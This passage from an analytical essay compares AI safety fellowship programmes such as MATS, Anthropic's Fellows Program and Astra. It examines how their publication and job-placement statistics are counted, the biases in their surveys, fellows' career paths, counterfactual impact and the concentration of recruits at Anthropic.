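*The Assistant Axis* could be counted twice, once for MATS and once for Anthropic. MATS's page for the paper, by Lu and colleagues, presents Lu as a MATS fellow and does not mention her other fellowship, but Anthropic has just as good a claim to the paper. If one programme had 100 papers and the other had 60, and ten were joint, adding the totals would give 160 papers instead of 150 and count the joint papers' citations twice.

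The programmes' publication rates cannot simply be combined either, because each programme can truthfully include Lu among its fellows who published. MATS also does not always label people consistently within its own list. It names Alex Cloud as a fellow on a December 2026 paper about hidden tendencies in models, but only as an author on an October paper about a flaw in how models learn from rewards. It names only Lu as a fellow on *The Assistant Axis*, although Michala gives MATS as his affiliation on that paper.

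Someone comparing the programmes should therefore make a single list with a row for each paper and a column for each programme, and count the rows. It also helps to record whether a fellow led the work, based on the contributions statement or, if there isn't one, the order of authors. Joint papers are best grouped separately, because splitting the credit evenly would only be a guess about how much each programme contributed.

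## Judging the results and the place of each programme in the field

Besides papers, the programmes report what percentage of their fellows found work in AI safety. Each programme counts different people and a different kind of work, so these percentages are not directly comparable, even though they look similar.

| Programme | Date of figures | People counted | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Around January 2026 | First cohort in one version, "previous cohorts" in another | Over 80% produced papers; over 40% joined Anthropic or, in the other version, received an offer |
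| Anthropic Fellows Program | Autumn 2026 | More than 200 fellows for publications, past cohorts for jobs | Over 65% published work; over 35% joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety |
| MATS | 2024 | 72 alumni who answered a survey | 78% did alignment research, in a job or independently |
| MATS | Summer 2026 | Alumni who graduated before 2026 | 75% work in AI safety or security |
| Astra | 2026 | First cohort | Over 80% work full-time in AI safety |

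OpenAI's first fellows do not finish until February 2027, so they have no results to compare yet.

Constellation's figure for Astra counts only full-time roles, and the employers it names include Google DeepMind, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. But the figure covers only one cohort, whose fellows started in the winter of 2023–24 and have had more than two years to find jobs. Constellation gives no rate for later fellows in its call. Anthropic's first figures, which also came from an early cohort, did not hold over time.

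### Why Anthropic's rates fell

In a posting with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic told applicants that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. By the middle of the year, it gave the same figure for "one of our earlier cohorts" in the version of the posting in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. In the autumn, it said that over 65% of all fellows since early 2025 had produced papers.

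Part of the explanation is probably that the first cohort was tiny. An unofficial copy of an earlier Anthropic page links both of the original figures to that cohort, for which the company had planned 10 to 15 places. If 15 people took part, at least 13 must have produced papers for the rate to pass 80%, and at least seven must have joined the company. With three fewer people producing papers, the first rate would have been 67%. With two fewer joining the company, the second would have been 33%. Rates based on so few people were a poor guide to how a programme of 200 would turn out.

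Timing may also explain the fall, because Anthropic calculates its publication rate from all participants, and the fellows who started in July were probably still working on their projects when it published the figure. A rate of 65% among 200 fellows means 130 have published. That is 80% of about 163 people, so if 80% of fellows eventually publish, the fall disappears if the other 37 haven't had time, which is a believable number for one recent cohort. Anthropic also changed its wording from "produced papers" to "published work", which could move the rate in either direction, since some fellows release tools instead of papers and some papers never come out.

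Delay explains less of the fall in the hiring rate, because Anthropic bases that rate on past cohorts only. The definition matters more. In the January posting, over 40% of fellows had "received a full-time offer", while in the unofficial copy over 40% had joined. Both can be true only if nearly everyone accepted. If the 40% were offers and one in eight of them was declined, 35% would have joined, even though Anthropic wanted to hire fellows just as often. The newer figure also counts only people who joined to work on safety, so it may leave out fellows hired to make training faster.

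Anthropic may have less use for junior researchers than it once did. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior roles make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. Over the same period, the use of AI agents grew rapidly, and by August agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and the ability to implement things, which are the strongest skills of many fellows.

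Still, the number of fellows Anthropic hired may have risen even though the share fell. If 150 fellows had finished by autumn, 35% of them would be more than 50 people, compared with perhaps seven from the first cohort. Anthropic's published figures are not enough to separate the hiring shift from the other explanations. The later rates are the better starting point for an applicant, but they describe people who have already finished. Someone who starts in 2027 may have a lower than one-in-three chance of a job at Anthropic.

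### What the MATS figures include

MATS counts 631 alumni. Its 75% figure covers only those who graduated before 2026, which is sensible because recent graduates have had little time to look for work. MATS earlier reported 80% for alumni who took part before 2025, so its rate has fallen too. It also says that 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active, and that alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives. If the 10% refers to all 631, that is about 63 people, or roughly two founders per initiative.

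MATS does not explain in its call how it traced all these people. It gave more detail about a 2024 survey, which shows how much an outcome figure can leave out. MATS wrote to all participants in its first four programmes, which ended in summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied, and 78% of them said they were working on alignment.

If 72 people are 46% of the total, there were about 157 alumni. Of those who replied, 56 worked on alignment. The other 85 did not reply, and the true share depends on what they were doing:

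true share = 0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × q

Here q is the share of alumni who did not answer the survey but worked on alignment, out of all those who did not answer. The true share for all alumni was 36% if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment and 90% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot rule them out. The range would be just as wide for a bigger programme with the same response rate.

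The usual guess is that people who have left a field are less likely to answer questions about it, but someone with a demanding new job in a safety team might also ignore the email. If half of the alumni who didn't reply worked on alignment, the true share was about 63%. MATS now reports 75%, which makes the bottom of the range hard to believe. That figure covers more people and includes security work, though, so it can't confirm the 78% either.

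The 78% also includes the 29% of respondents who were doing alignment research independently. Only 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control (the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are not trustworthy). Some independent researchers have a steady grant, but one alumnus described short-term grants as too stressful to go back to. Constellation's definition requires a full-time role at an organisation, and on that definition the MATS figure would be much nearer to 49% than to 78%.

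Only one respondent reported working on AI capabilities. MATS later added two alumni who had replied too late for the statistics, bringing the total to three and correcting an earlier list of five. One of the three was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another worked on both alignment and pretraining there. The third was helping startups that were meant to make AI safer, so even a person's own label for their work can be misleading.

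### Where fellows go next

An outsider's count would avoid some of these problems. For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed by hand the profiles of 647 people who listed one of nine fellowships on LinkedIn, including MATS (218 people) and GovAI, an AI governance fellowship (118). The nine do not include Astra or the Anthropic Fellows Program, so Clay's data cannot be used to check either programme's claims.

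Clay found that 139 people, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 had done both. He thought it inefficient that more than a tenth needed another fellowship afterwards. One commenter, who had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had already done MATS, was less worried and compared repeat fellowships to students doing several internships before they graduate. Another reader wondered how many people do another fellowship mainly for the money and would do just as well with a grant.

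MATS fellows were more likely to have done another fellowship before (15.1%) than after (6.9%). Fellows at ERA, another research fellowship, were more likely to have done another one after (20.2%) than before (9.5%). MATS therefore tends to come late for people who do more than one fellowship.

Clay estimated that about 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide what counted as safety, and he warned readers to treat the result as rough. In reply to a reader, he estimated that about 30 alumni, or 4.5%, worked outside the safety teams at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models.

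Both estimates have the same weakness as the MATS survey. Clay believed that his profiles covered between a third and a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to keep an AI safety fellowship on their profiles. The share still in safety is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and the 4.5% could be too low.

### The programmes as steps in a career

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* includes a grid of programmes, meant to show rejected applicants where else they could go. MATS, Astra, the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship are together at the top level for technical research. One level below are SPAR and AI Safety Camp, part-time programmes where people try a first project, and ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills that most safety research needs. Introductory courses and weekend hackathons are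 lower still.

The author filled in the grid with Claude's help and admitted that the placements were "somewhat vibes based". One commenter objected that SPAR and AI Safety Camp should not be on the same level as ERA, which is full-time, paid and competitive. The objection seems right, and it matters for anyone planning their finances, because one programme can pay while another on the same level does not.

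Clay's data give some support to the order. He found 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. Yet about 85% of the MATS fellows in his data listed no earlier fellowship, though Clay pointed out that some had probably left a less competitive programme off their profile. Spending a year working up through the levels before applying would still be a mistake. MATS and Anthropic both accept people with no background in machine learning if they show promise in other ways.

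The path is much clearer for researchers than for anyone else. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that almost all entry programmes are for researchers, despite broad agreement that research is not the most neglected career in the field. MATS now has a track for founders and field-builders, which partly addresses this.

Research topics depend on what mentors want to supervise. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), collected the public projects and mentor streams of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled each by theme, treating every project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. This is a good way to see what is on offer, but it doesn't show how many fellows work on each topic, because one stream may take five and another none. Fellows' interests also matter. In the 2024 survey, MATS found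 that an interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among alumni who planned to stay in research.

Fellows normally go on to a job, a PhD or an extension of the fellowship. Two residencies from 2026 add another option, mainly for people who already have a record of their own. The MATS Residency lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. Its Bridge track is for experienced researchers moving into AI safety, its Incubation track is for people starting an organisation or a new line of research, and its Anchor track offers a two-year post as a staff researcher. MATS asks Anchor applicants to explain why they want this post instead of a PhD or a postdoctoral position. Applications for the first intake have closed, and the next window opens in March 2027.

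MATS residents pursue their own research agenda. At the Anthropic Residency, a short, highly paid post for established technical leaders, residents work on problems that Anthropic's researchers outline, and they can use frontier models. Anthropic says the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing increasingly matters in AI research, which fits the change in its hiring. A professor who already has an agenda in AI safety would have more freedom at MATS, while one who needs to learn how frontier models work would probably learn faster at Anthropic.

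The Bridge track also accepts MATS alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab". Evidently some alumni want a lab job but can't get one yet.

### How much of the success is the programme's own

None of the percentages so far measures a programme's counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what its fellows would have done without it. Suppose 70% of the people one programme accepts would have entered AI safety anyway, and 80% do so after the fellowship. Its effect is 10 percentage points. Another programme accepts outsiders, of whom only 10% would have entered the field anyway, and 40% do so after the fellowship. Its effect is 30 percentage points, three times that of the first programme, even though its success rate is half as high.

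A high success rate may mostly reflect good selection, especially at programmes that reject nearly everyone, because the people they choose would often have done well anyway.

MATS has at least asked its alumni how the programme affected their publications. Of those who had published, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and because MATS combined the two answers, the figure doesn't show how many people chose "probably". Ten per cent said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said it had made the work much better. The most common kind of publication was a post on the LessWrong forum.

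Founders were sometimes more definite. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. The founder of Timaeus, another research organisation, thought something like its agenda would have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. MATS may also have had a negative effect on some people. A former machine learning engineer thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another alumnus would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was not sure the change was for the better.

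These are all guesses about what would have happened without the programme, and people who enjoyed it may credit it with too much. A stronger test would compare the later careers of applicants who only just missed a place with those of applicants who only just got one. The two groups should be similar at the start, so any later difference would mostly come from the fellowship. Some programmes already identify their near misses so that they can send them a more encouraging rejection. Clay wrote that several people who run fellowships badly wanted a measure of counterfactual effect, but he did not yet know how to produce one.

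Even the near-miss comparison is hard to interpret, because someone who narrowly misses MATS may go to Astra or Anthropic instead. Many probably would, given that more than a fifth of Clay's alumni have done two or more fellowships. If both groups then did equally well, MATS might still be valuable, since the result would only show that another programme could replace it.

### Recruitment into one company

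Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger said in 2025 that the Fellows Program and MATS were probably the company's main source of safety recruits. His remark can be quoted both by people who worry about the concentration of talent and by people who think the programmes are doing what the field needs.

The worry is that experienced safety researchers are scarce, and that a company that trains newcomers on its own priorities and then hires the best of them leaves fewer for everyone else. Government institutes and independent evaluators need the same people, partly to check what companies like Anthropic are doing. A fellow who hopes for a job at Anthropic also has a reason to avoid projects that would embarrass it. As the argument over non-safety projects showed, a place in one of the newer workstreams may not add to safety research at all.

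But Hubinger's remark applies to MATS as well. If Anthropic closed its programme, it could still recruit from an independent one where its employees are mentors. The concentration comes mostly from the number of safety jobs at Anthropic, and less from who runs the fellowship.

Anthropic's mentors already worked at the company, so the Fellows Program did not take them away from other organisations. It could still reduce the time they give to MATS, but most of the company's named safety mentors work in both programmes. In the 2024 survey, MATS found that the most valuable mentors had more experience and more time for their scholars, and that several of them were safety researchers at large AI companies. If company researchers were barred from mentoring, newcomers would lose some of their best teachers.

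Mentors may not be the only scarce resource. In the same survey, 82% of alumni said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Any programme with a good cohort can provide peers, whether or not a company runs it.

Company money is a real addition to the field's funding. Even at the older stipend, a four-month place with its computing budget costs Anthropic about $127,000, excluding the mentor's time. OpenAI's $10 million grant round would have covered fewer than 80 such places. It is uncertain how much extra talent the high stipend attracts. Thirty per cent of the MATS alumni who answered a 2024 survey said they would have taken part without a stipend, but the survey could not include people who never applied because they couldn't afford to.

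tilmanr, in *tilmanr's shortform*, an online post, argued that even a much larger MATS or Astra would miss many capable people. Some don't want to relocate or give up a secure income, and others don't see themselves as the kind of person these programmes are for. The post therefore called for new programmes aimed at narrower groups, such as quantitative traders or historians. One reply was that the field has too few paid positions, so people who finish the training may find no job, lose what they have learned and leave.

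If that reply is right, jobs are the most valuable thing a company can add. Anthropic employs more than a third of its past fellows, whereas a nonprofit that trains people but cannot hire them depends on other employers. The case for company programmes is therefore stronger than the case against them, as long as independent programmes continue and other employers can still compete for the graduates.

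It is hard to tell whether they can, because Anthropic does not say what happened to the rest of its fellows, only that it has supported "many more" into full-time safety work at other organisations. If that means most of the remaining two-thirds, the programme supplies more researchers to the rest of the field than to Anthropic, but the critics have a much better argument if it means a dozen people.
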